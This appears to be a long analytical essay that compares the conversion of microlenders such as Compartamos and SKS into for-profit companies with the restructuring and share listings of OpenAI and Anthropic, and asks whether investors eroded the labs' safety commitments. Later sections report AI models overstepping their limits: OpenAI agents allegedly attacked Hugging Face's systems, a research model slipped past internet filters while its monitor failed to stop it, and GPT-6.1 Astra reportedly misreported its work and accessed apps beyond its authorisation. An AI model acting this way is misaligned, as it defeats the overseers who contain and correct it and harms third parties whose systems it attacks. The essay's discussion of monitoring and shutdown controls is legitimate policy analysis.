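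The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI misused charitable assets. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, insisted that the decision was substantive because Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. That is a reason to stop Musk from suing late, but it does not show whether the conversion was lawful. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the federal appeals court for the region (The Decoder, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, since appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact and substantial evidence supported this one (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December.

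Musk lost because he sued too late, but California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a claim over charitable assets. Bonta's agreement with OpenAI also expressly reserves all his rights. He would have to explain why he was challenging a restructuring he had agreed not to oppose, but new facts about the price or OpenAI's conduct could give him a reason.

The trial made some facts public. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Musk's lawyers also questioned him about an old journal entry in which he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. No court ever made the founders of Compartamos explain under oath how they set the price of the charity's loans.

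### Federal agencies

In July 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, to look at OpenAI's planned listing. Coalition members Aguilar and Bracy wanted the agency to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI had disclosed every risk arising from its governance. They noted that the SEC was instead proposing to require less disclosure from companies that list at higher valuations. They also revealed that Bonta's office, replying to a public records request, had confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI.

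Aguilar and Bracy want the charity to be strong, yet oddly they warn investors that its duty to humanity could lead it to act against the share price, a burden OpenAI's rivals don't have. An SEC order to disclose this risk would protect people who buy the shares. It might also help the mission indirectly, because shareholders who had been warned could hardly complain if the Foundation delayed a model. But the SEC's job is to make sure buyers know what they are getting, and it has no mandate to judge whether OpenAI is keeping its promises to the public.

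The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is closer to the public's concerns, since it can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible violations. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Unlike the agreements of 2025, the inquiry does not depend on a lab having a nonprofit parent. Anthropic has acknowledged that the inquiry could change how it designs its models, but the FTC has not announced a finding against either lab.

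### Whether competition helps

A borrower benefits directly when lenders compete on price. If a rival offers the same loan at 60%, she can switch, and Compartamos has a reason to cut its own rate. Rules like the CAT requirement support this competition by making prices easier to compare.

The AI labs say that competition works against caution. In its Charter, a statement of principles adopted before it had any commercial products, OpenAI warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Delaware's officials regarded the Charter as one of their main gains in 2025. However, California's agreement requires the company only to publish it. The company's certificate of incorporation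 does not include the promise to stop and assist, and Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would have to be there to be legally binding.

The labs' argument is plausible because customers can see which model is more capable but not how carefully a lab tested it. Suppose a lab spends three extra months on tests while its rival does not. Some customers will leave during those months, and avoiding a danger they never saw will win few of them back. If the law required both labs to spend the three months, neither would lose customers to the other. A lab's promise to investors or a charity cannot achieve that because it binds only that lab.

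Competition may still reward some kinds of caution. A bank or hospital that buys an AI system wants it to be reliable, and may pay more for one that does not leak its data. This gives a lab a reason to prevent failures that hurt its customers, but much less reason to prevent its model from attacking somebody else's computers, as OpenAI's agents allegedly did.

When several lenders compete for the same borrowers, they may lend to women who already owe money elsewhere, as happened before the repayment crisis in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Competitors can also serve as an excuse, as when ACCION defended Compartamos's rates by pointing to what other lenders charged. A lab that blames competition for a hasty release should likewise have to show what it would have lost by waiting.

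## What happened to borrowers and at other converted lenders

For years nobody forced Compartamos to charge less, but even a loan at 100% a year can leave a borrower better off if she earns more than that with the money. This was possible in Mexico, where earlier research had put the return on extra capital in very small businesses at about 200% a year, according to *Microcredit Impacts* (Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman, 2015). The paper reports a randomised trial of how Compartamos loans affected the women offered them.

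### The trial in Sonora

In early 2009 Compartamos was preparing to lend for the first time in the north-central part of Sonora, a state on the border with Arizona. The researchers divided the area into 250 neighbourhoods and towns and chose half at random. In those places the bank's staff went door to door promoting its group loan for women. The other places had to wait until the research was over. Violence later forced the researchers to drop 12 places, which left 238.

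Between November 2011 and March 2012, interviewers who did not know about the experiment surveyed 16,560 women who had a business, wanted to start one or would consider taking a loan. By then Compartamos had been lending in the chosen places for 27 months on average. The bank paid for part of the research, but the researchers kept full control over the surveys and how they interpreted the results.

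The loans ran for 16 weeks at an annual rate of about 110%, and a woman's first loan averaged 3,946 pesos, or about $330. In the chosen areas, 18.9% of the women surveyed had borrowed from Compartamos, compared with 5.8% elsewhere. The borrowers elsewhere had probably given a relative's address or a work address.

| Outcome | Average without the expansion | Change with the expansion |
|---|---|---|
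| Business revenue, past two weeks | 450 pesos | +121 pesos |
| Business expenses, past two weeks | 327 pesos | +119 pesos |
| Business profit, past two weeks | 145 pesos | None |
| Household income from jobs, past month | 4,541 pesos | No clear change |
| Weekly spending on cigarettes, sweets and soda | 98 pesos | −6 pesos |
| Women whose household sold an asset to help repay a loan, past two years | 4.9% | −1 percentage point |

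These figures compare all the women surveyed, including the large majority who never borrowed from Compartamos. The expansion added borrowers equal to only 13% of the sample. If the whole effect fell on them, the effect per additional borrower was about eight times the figure in the table.

Women in the chosen places ran somewhat bigger businesses, but they were no more likely to have a business and their profits were no higher. They had slightly more say in household decisions and trusted other people a little more. They scored better on a 20-question test for depression, by 0.046 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary). If the whole improvement came from the additional borrowers, their scores improved by roughly a third of a standard deviation on average, which would be worthwhile. Of the 37 outcomes, 12 showed a statistically significant change, and most of the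 changes were small.

Fewer households sold belongings to repay a loan, even though more were in debt. The loans may therefore have helped some families through a bad month. But women in the chosen places were also slightly more likely to borrow from moneylenders, pawnshops, friends or relatives. Angelucci and colleagues suggest some may have needed this money to repay Compartamos.

The averages could hide serious harm to a few women, so the researchers also compared the worst-off women in the two sets of places. They found little sign of harm, apart from lower spending on food among the households that spent least. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because if some poor women gained while a similar number lost, the bottom of the distribution could look much the same in both sets of places.

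The results don't support the claim that Compartamos was a loan shark ruining its customers. They also weaken the bank's defence that high profits let it reach more women sooner. That defence holds only if the women it reached gained a good deal, and in Sonora they gained little on average.

### Whether cheaper loans would have done more good

The trial measured the effect of access to Compartamos loans at 110%. Everyone who borrowed from the bank paid about the same price, so the trial cannot show what loans at 60% would have done. It also does not compare borrowing with having no credit at all, because more than half of the households in the comparison areas had taken out a loan in the previous two years, in a market where microloans cost about 130%. The bank's first clients in the 1990s had fewer lenders to choose from, so they may have gained more from its arrival.

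A rough calculation shows that the benefit of a lower price would be hard to detect in a trial like this. A woman who kept the average loan of 6,462 pesos going all year paid about 150 pesos in interest every two weeks, so halving the rate would have saved her nearly 80 pesos in that time. Because only an extra 13% of those surveyed borrowed, the saving averaged over everyone surveyed is about 10 pesos each. The trial's estimate of business profit had a margin of error of about 76 pesos either way. The trial could therefore have missed savings that mattered to a borrower, as well as a rise or fall of up to half in the average woman's profit.

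The best evidence on price is still the bank's own experiment with lower rates. In the version published in 2019, Karlan and Zinman found that profits began to rise in the second year after the larger cut, though the estimates are noisy. Angelucci and colleagues combine the two studies and suggest that lower rates would not have reduced the bank's profits and could have helped borrowers more. This is plausible, but the price experiment took place in other parts of Mexico and did not measure borrowers' incomes.

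### Why loan size is a poor measure of drift

Observers who thought Compartamos was abandoning its poorest clients pointed to its average loan, which more than tripled between 1999 and 2006.

Loan size is quite a good guide to borrowers' poverty when comparing lenders. Cull and colleagues cite a study in which lenders reported how many of their borrowers were poor. A lender whose share of loans under $300 was 10 percentage points higher typically reported a share of poor borrowers about 9 points higher. The lenders supplied both figures, so the true link may be weaker.

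Average loan size is a much worse guide to changes at a single lender. Microlenders start new customers on small loans and offer larger ones to those who repay. In Sonora, the average loan was more than one and a half times the average first loan, even though Compartamos had been there for less than three years. The average loan will therefore grow at a lender that keeps its customers, even if it hasn't moved to richer ones.

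Repeat borrowing alone would hardly explain such a large increase in the average loan, but CGAP pointed out that Compartamos had also raised its limit on first loans. The old average was low partly because Compartamos had been willing to lend less.

A better measure would be the share of new clients below a fixed poverty line. The available evidence does not show that Compartamos left poor women for richer customers. If it drifted, it was mainly in how much it kept from each loan and who received the surplus.

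### How charities and banks differ

Compartamos was unusual among commercial lenders. Cull and colleagues compared charity-type microlenders with microfinance banks, using data from 2002 to 2004.

| Median lender | Charity-type | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Average loan, relative to the income of a household poorer than 80% of the country | 48% | 224% |
| Women among borrowers | 85% | 52% |
| Interest yield after inflation | 25% | 13% |
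| Return on equity | 3.4% | 10.0% |

The typical bank charged about half as much as the typical charity, mainly because its loans were much larger. Compartamos made small loans to women, as the charities did, but its profits were far higher than a typical bank's. The cutoff for the most profitable quarter of banks was a return of 22.9%, less than half of what Compartamos earned in 2005.

Charities that covered their costs still resembled other charities, and at the median 86% of their borrowers were women. Evidently, a lender could become profitable without leaving its original customers. But the comparison shows little about the effects of conversion, because it does not follow any lender from one legal form to the other. A charity that already serves shopkeepers with steady incomes may find it easier to become a bank. Its customers would then be richer than those of other charities both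 before and after it converted.

In *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) followed 379 lenders in 74 countries over several years, using rating agency reports covering 1998 to 2008. The average loan did not grow, although average income in developing countries nearly doubled. Lenders also did not move from group to individual lending or from villages to towns, though fewer said they gave preference to women.

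Loans tended to be larger where profit per client was higher, which supports the critics' suspicion of profit. But high costs had a stronger effect on loan size. A lender that spends a lot on each client needs larger loans to cover the expense, so an inefficient charity may be more tempted to stop serving poor customers than an efficient company.

Making larger loans also changes a lender's costs and profits, so it is hard to tell which caused which. Mersland and Strøm therefore used earlier figures from the same lenders, along with national data such as growth and inflation, to predict costs and profits. They also allowed for lasting differences between lenders. But their sample of rated lenders mixes charities, converted lenders and companies that had always been commercial, and they called for separate research on conversions. The sample may also leave out charities with no interest in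 investors, because lenders usually sought a rating to attract outside money.

### Lenders before and after conversion

D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues (2017), in *From NGOs to Banks*, studied that question using data on 66 microlenders that had turned from charities into companies with shareholders. They used each lender's record before conversion, its size, its age and the state of the economy to predict what would have happened if it had stayed a charity. They treated the gap between the prediction and the actual result as the effect of converting.

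Average interest yields at converted lenders fell from 39.5% before conversion to 33.6% afterwards. Yields had begun to fall about three years before conversion, so D'Espallier and colleagues attribute only 3.9 of the 5.9 percentage points to conversion itself. Running costs fell by more than 9 cents per dollar lent, of which they attribute 1.1 cents to conversion. Donations and subsidised loans shrank, while deposits and commercial borrowing grew.

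Prices fell at the typical converted lender, which is evidence against treating Compartamos as proof that shareholders mean higher prices. Prices also fell at Compartamos after 2000, though from a much higher level. Returns to shareholders are harder to judge. In the main analysis, return on equity fell at first and then rose well above the predicted level from about the fifth year, but most alternative calculations showed a negative effect over the whole period.

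However, the average loan grew from $566 to $1,368, most sharply in the year of conversion and the year after. Larger loans cost less per dollar to administer, so the average rate could have fallen without any existing borrower paying less. Roy Mersland, who worked on both studies, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the larger loans could mean lenders had moved to wealthier customers. They could also mean that lenders with more money could offer the same customers the amounts they needed, and averages cannot show which was more common.

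The main difficulty in all such research is that lenders choose whether and when to convert. Comparing each lender with its own past removes permanent differences, such as its country or a founder's unusual talent, but not the effect of timing. Suppose a charity converts because it has just found a cheaper way to lend and wants capital to expand. Its interest rates would probably have fallen anyway, but the comparison would attribute at least part of the fall to conversion. D'Espallier and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no comparison group of similar charities that did not convert.

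Other researchers have used such comparison groups. In the studies that D'Espallier and colleagues review, Frank compared 25 converted lenders with 25 that had not converted, and Chahine and Tannir matched 68 with 68. Both found that the converted lenders reached more borrowers but made larger loans. Frank also found that the share of women among their borrowers fell, and Wagenaar found the same in a larger international dataset. But researchers can match lenders only on traits they can observe, such as size and age. Two charities matched this way may still have very different ambitions, and the more ambitious one is more likely to convert.

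None of these methods is good enough to settle the matter, but they all indicate that loans usually grow after conversion, and two of the studies suggest that women become a smaller share of borrowers. Compartamos fits only the first pattern. Its profits were exceptional even for its industry. CGAP's *Microcredit Interest Rates and Their Determinants* (2013) found that returns on equity were falling across the industry and that the share of borrowers' payments going to profit had dropped sharply.

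Conversion does not necessarily end the use of public money. A World Bank analysis found that charity-type microlenders received 18.4 cents of subsidy for every dollar lent, while for-profit commercial banks received 14.5 cents. Because the banks made much larger loans, they could easily have received more subsidy per customer than the charities.

### SKS and the crisis in Andhra Pradesh

In India, SKS Microfinance followed the same path as Compartamos, but with a much worse outcome. Vikram Akula founded it as a charity in 1997 in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. It moved its lending into a for-profit company in 2005 and raised venture capital from investors including the American firm Sequoia. In August 2010 it became the first Indian microlender to list its shares, in an offering that raised about $350 million. Existing holders sold more than half of the shares on offer, and the rest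 were new shares that raised money for the company.

SKS charged roughly 25% to 30% a year, far less than Compartamos. The danger came from how fast it and its rivals grew. SKS grew from fewer than two million members in March 2008 to nearly seven million two years later. Several large lenders competed for borrowers in the same villages in Andhra Pradesh, where the state also supported its own network of women's savings and loan groups. Many women borrowed from more than one lender, and some used a new loan to repay an old one.

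In the autumn of 2010, newspapers and state officials linked dozens of suicides to pressure from microlenders' collectors. In mid-October, two months after the SKS listing, the state government issued an emergency order. It required lenders to register in every district, stop collecting at borrowers' homes and get official approval before lending to anyone who already had a loan. Some politicians told borrowers not to repay. Repayment in the state fell from about 99% to roughly 10% of what was due.

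SKS had more than a quarter of its loans in Andhra Pradesh. It lost about 13.6 billion rupees in the year to March 2012, nearly as much as its offering had raised, and its shares fell by more than 90% from their peak. Akula left in November 2011. In February 2012 the Associated Press reported that an investigation commissioned by SKS had linked its employees to at least seven of the suicides. SKS disputed that it was to blame.

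The timing suggests that SKS's listing in August 2010 was not to blame. SKS had made most of its loans before then, and two months were too short for public shareholders to have changed how it lent. Its main rivals in Andhra Pradesh, Spandana and Share, had not listed, and their borrowers stopped paying too. Officials in one district of the state had also closed about 50 branches of those two lenders over similar complaints in 2006, four years before any Indian microlender went public.

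The prospect of a listing is a more plausible cause. Investors who had bought into SKS expected to sell at a high price, and the price depended on growth. That gave managers a reason to open branches and sign up borrowers quickly, and less reason to ask whether a woman already owed money elsewhere. But private investors were backing other lenders as well, and competition among the lenders could have produced the same rush even if none had planned to list. No evidence cleanly separates the effect of a planned listing from the effect of competition.

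The listing probably made SKS an easier political target. It put a public price on a company that lent to poor women, just as the state was hearing stories of borrowers driven to despair. The government had other reasons to act, including the rivalry between the lenders and its own savings groups, so it might have intervened anyway. The sudden collapse in repayment had more to do with the order and the politicians' encouragement than with borrowers being unable to pay, since repayment held up much better in other states.

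The end of lending hurt people too. The economists Emily Breza and Cynthia Kinnan later studied districts outside Andhra Pradesh in which lenders had cut back because of their losses in the state. Wages and household spending fell more in the districts that depended most on those lenders. This is consistent with the small effects in Sonora, because losing credit suddenly across a whole district is different from gaining one more lender. It also shows that a state can harm borrowers by shutting down lenders that have treated some of them badly.

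### Equitas and Ujjivan

Two other Indian microlenders listed in the spring of 2016 without a similar disaster. Equitas raised about $330 million in April, and Ujjivan raised about $130 million a few weeks later. Both had been companies from the start, so neither had a charity's business to transfer. They had permission to become small finance banks, which can take deposits but must lend mainly to small borrowers. To qualify, they needed majority Indian ownership, and the listings let foreign shareholders, including development investors, sell to Indian ones.

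Since 2010, India's central bank had limited how many microlenders could lend to the same woman and how much she could owe them in total. It had also capped what large microlenders could charge at 10 percentage points above their cost of funds, which was stricter than the 15 points Muhammad Yunus had proposed. Buyers of Equitas and Ujjivan shares therefore knew that neither company could raise its profits by charging whatever borrowers would pay.

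The two listings show that microlenders can go public under strict limits and still find plenty of buyers. They are weaker evidence of whether the owners would have shown restraint on their own, because the central bank had already imposed it. They also show the risk of judging a listing by what happens next. In November 2016, about half a year after both companies listed, the Indian government suddenly withdrew most of the country's banknotes, and many borrowers fell behind because they had no cash. Repayment problems therefore soon followed these listings too, although the shareholders did not cause them.

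## How the AI labs have behaved under investor pressure

India's central bank limited how far Equitas and Ujjivan could pursue profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly set their own limits, in mission statements and safety policies that they are free to rewrite. Since early 2025 they have loosened some of those limits, but they have also made decisions that slowed them down and cost them money. Investor pressure may explain part of this, and so may competition between the labs or their leaders' beliefs about how to make AI safe.

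### OpenAI's mission statement

US charities describe their mission on a public annual tax form. On its form for 2022, OpenAI said it was building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return from its form for 2024, which became public in November 2025. The mission was now "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

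Ebrahim reads this as an explicit signal that OpenAI now puts profits above safety. The timing partly supports him. In October 2024, investors had made their funding conditional on a restructuring, and the form appeared within weeks of the recapitalisation. Investor pressure best explains why OpenAI dropped the phrase about financial return, which no longer suited a company issuing ordinary shares.

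Investor pressure is a weaker explanation for the removal of "safely" from the mission statement on OpenAI's tax form. The new sentence is almost the same as one in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which predates any outside shareholders and discusses safety at length. OpenAI may just have brought the form into line with wording it already used elsewhere. Ebrahim acknowledges that the company still mentions safety when it explains the mission on its website.

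The deletion could still matter because OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety. Ebrahim thinks it will be hard to hold them to account for safety if the mission does not mention it. A director who approved a risky model could argue that humanity would benefit from having it sooner, and the old wording would have made that argument harder to defend.

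### Changes to the safety frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are published policies that require stronger precautions as each lab's models become more dangerous. Both policies have changed since 2023.

| Subject | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: releasing a dangerous model | 2023: only if the risk remaining after safeguards scores "medium" or lower | April 2025: only once the risks of a "High" capability model are "sufficiently minimized" |
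| OpenAI: less careful rivals | 2023: no exception | April 2025: OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic: theft of a model | Before May 2025: stricter security covers insiders in general | May 2025: it no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic: stopping work | 2023: pause if models become more dangerous than the safeguards can handle | February 2026: no general promise to pause alone |

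It is debatable whether OpenAI's rule on releases became weaker. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. But whether safeguards "sufficiently" reduce a risk is a matter of judgement. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Senior management can accept or reject its advice, subject to oversight by the board's safety committee. The people who decide whether a risk is small enough are therefore also responsible for the company's revenue.

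The exception for careless rivals is easier to explain, since it is explicitly about competition. Under its own conditions, OpenAI would have to announce any change, satisfy itself that the overall risk would not rise much, and remain more careful than the rival. Even so, the rule gives OpenAI a ready excuse for lowering its standards.

Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model the standard covered. Protecting a model against employees who already have access to it is very difficult, and under the old rule Anthropic may have promised more than any company could deliver. But the timing invites the suspicion that Anthropic changed the rule to keep its launch date.

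The change in February 2026 was much larger. Anthropic had promised to stop training stronger models if it could not make them safe enough. It now promised to delay only in narrower circumstances, chiefly if it was ahead of its rivals and the risk of catastrophe was serious. In exchange, it promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped on its own while competitors raced ahead.

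Anthropic says its commitment to scaling safely has not changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That is hard to accept on pausing, because Anthropic's promise to pause now depends on what other labs are doing, unlike before.

Kaplan said Anthropic dropped its earlier promise because of competition, which fits its leaders' belief since founding the company that the world is safer with a careful lab at the frontier. There is little evidence of direct pressure from investors. They had put in $30 billion less than two weeks earlier, while the promise was still in force, so it evidently did not deter them, unless Anthropic had told them it was about to drop it. But pressure from competitors is hard to separate from pressure from investors, because a lab that falls behind loses customers and then struggles to raise the money it needs to catch up.

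Not every revision has loosened the rules. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers released models and, in some cases, models that OpenAI uses only internally. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to document their safety precautions before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It described full safety cases, like those nuclear operators prepare, as a goal.

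### Decisions about money

Anthropic's need for capital changed at least one of its policies. In 2024 it had reportedly ruled out Saudi Arabia as a shareholder. In a message to staff that leaked in July 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. He disliked enriching dictators, but thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without their money. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion funding round that September. This is the clearest case of either lab setting aside a scruple for money, because Amodei gave that reason himself.

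OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, less than two years after Sam Altman called advertising a last resort. The company said that adverts would pay for wider access and would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Compartamos's founders similarly argued that profits let them reach more women. The obvious explanation for the adverts is that OpenAI needed revenue, since it was spending far more than its customers paid. Adverts give the company a reason to keep people talking to its model for longer, although they do not in themselves make a model dangerous. Ebrahim notes that many of the people suing OpenAI accuse it of psychological manipulation.

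In the same month, the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its contract with the department was worth up to $200 million, equal to about 4% of its 2025 revenue. The government told federal agencies to stop using Claude and declared the company a supply chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. Investor pressure alone would not explain why Anthropic, within days, both weakened its promise to pause and accepted a serious commercial loss to keep two other restrictions.

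### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He thought researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

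Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent system under control. Hubinger was speaking for himself, but a lab that had turned against its mission would probably not let a senior safety researcher say this ten weeks before it sold shares to the public.

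David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, left the company in early October. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI labs to work like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup so that a single mistake could not cause a disaster.

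OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. This reply addressed particular safeguards, but Robinson had complained about the culture. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He added that staff were too busy sprinting to consider major changes, and concluded that the push for safety had to come from outside.

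Coxon blamed competition, and Robinson blamed haste and the old Silicon Valley belief that any problem can be fixed later. Neither resignation is good evidence that shareholders were making the decisions. A company may rush out products to impress investors, to beat a rival or because its engineers enjoy it, and an employee would see much the same thing in each case.

People who resign in protest know things outsiders do not, but they are not typical of their colleagues, some of whom may be less alarmed and others may be afraid to speak. In the same week as Robinson's essay, news broke that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) quotes the company as saying the researchers had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, replied that the kind of information mattered a great deal.

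凤凰网 also quotes online commenters who sneered that anyone leaving an AI lab on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they had sold. Employees who can sell their shares can afford to leave and criticise the company, so a listing might lead to more such resignations even if the labs' conduct stays the same.

### OpenAI's pauses

The best evidence against mission drift at OpenAI comes from the months after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had decided on 7 August that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

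OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it checked. Staff were expected to stop the activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false.

On 20 September a research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. Robinson wrote that the monitoring system raised the alarm but did not stop the model, and that staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. That was two hours over the limit OpenAI had set itself a month earlier. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

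OpenAI also cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits or report accurately on what it had done (Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards.

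In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out separate controls for research, internal use and public release. Frontier training now takes place without internet access, and a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The delay in September was between the alarm and the decision to stop, so a faster switch will help only if a person or an automatic rule triggers it promptly.

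These decisions delayed research and lost OpenAI a launch, which is evidence against the idea that it will always put revenue first. But they did not require it to choose between investors and the public. Investors had good reason to want the company to stop its agents from attacking strangers' computers, particularly before a listing and with California's attorney general investigating. Customers do not want a model that lies about its work either. Gentera faced a similarly easy choice when it slowed its lending because more borrowers were falling behind on their payments.

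The interruptions were also short. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, weeks after deciding that it might be capable of critical cyberattacks, and released two more models the same month. Gangwar (2026) calls the pace of releases "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The safeguards added in August may have been good enough to justify the launch, but outsiders could not easily tell.

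OpenAI's managers seem to have made these decisions without the Foundation's safety committee having to force them. OpenAI's August announcement does not mention the committee, and the company's own head of safety gave the public explanation for the cancelled launch. The committee has since become better qualified to force such decisions. Paul Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's trust, joined it on 9 September and wrote that AI's rapid acceleration carried a serious risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near future.

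### Amodei's calls for limits

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a more capable group of agents than the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

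Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits on the speed of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever other labs did, and has since begun working with some. It made the slowdown conditional on coordination, part of which Amodei said would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

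Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November, the month of Anthropic's listing. In it he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at frontier labs, and would limit how fast the labs could let AI improve itself. He rejected a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can check one example, the dispute with the Defense Department.

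Anthropic takes the same position on acting alone in its prospectus. It will accept the evaluators, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The prospectus also lists Anthropic's safety stance among the risks to its business. Companies put every plausible danger in a prospectus, so this does not mean that Anthropic regrets the stance.

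According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also tells investors that its core plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of building better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. This is harder to reconcile with Amodei's essays, because he wants the law to slow that process. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic means to develop AI as fast as the law allows while asking for a stricter law. But then its mission depends on legislators, and investors can expect Anthropic not to slow down until legislators act.

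Critics suspect that the calls serve Anthropic's interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company was ahead of its rivals at the time and preparing to list, with talk of a potential market of more than $30 trillion. Limiting the pace of every lab can help whoever is ahead. But Amodei was asking for powers that regulators would use against his own company, and was telling prospective shareholders that its product could do catastrophic harm. He has warned about these dangers for years, so conviction probably explains the calls better than the listing. The listing may help explain why he made slowing down conditional on others doing the same.

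A lender that campaigned for a legal limit on interest rates but refused to lower its own would look insincere, since its borrowers would gain from a cut whatever other lenders did. Anthropic has a better excuse, because if it stopped alone, the public would still face the risks from every other lab. But this is a weaker reason not to delay a release by a few months. A delay would at least keep one dangerous model off the market for that time, and it might make it easier for a rival to do the same.

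Anthropic had plenty of cash when it took this position. Mowshowitz estimates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But it had promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, which is about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. Suppliers will expect payment even if a safety problem delays a model, so contracts like these put pressure on a company to grow, whoever owns its shares.

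### The order of events

| Date | Funding and listing | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | SoftBank leads a round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI | Both labs revise their safety frameworks |
| September to November 2025 | Anthropic raises $13 billion, including Gulf money; OpenAI recapitalises | OpenAI's tax form appears without "safely" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic raises $30 billion; OpenAI is negotiating with investors | Anthropic drops its general promise to pause and defies the Defense Department; OpenAI tests adverts |
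| March to June 2026 | OpenAI raises $122 billion; both labs prepare to list | |
| August 2026 | OpenAI tells staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause |
| September 2026 | Anthropic prepares its prospectus | Coxon resigns; Amodei calls for a slowdown; OpenAI pauses again and cancels a launch |
| October 2026 | Anthropic files its prospectus publicly | Robinson's resignation becomes public |
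| November 2026 | Anthropic lists | OpenAI publishes new controls; Amodei outlines a law |

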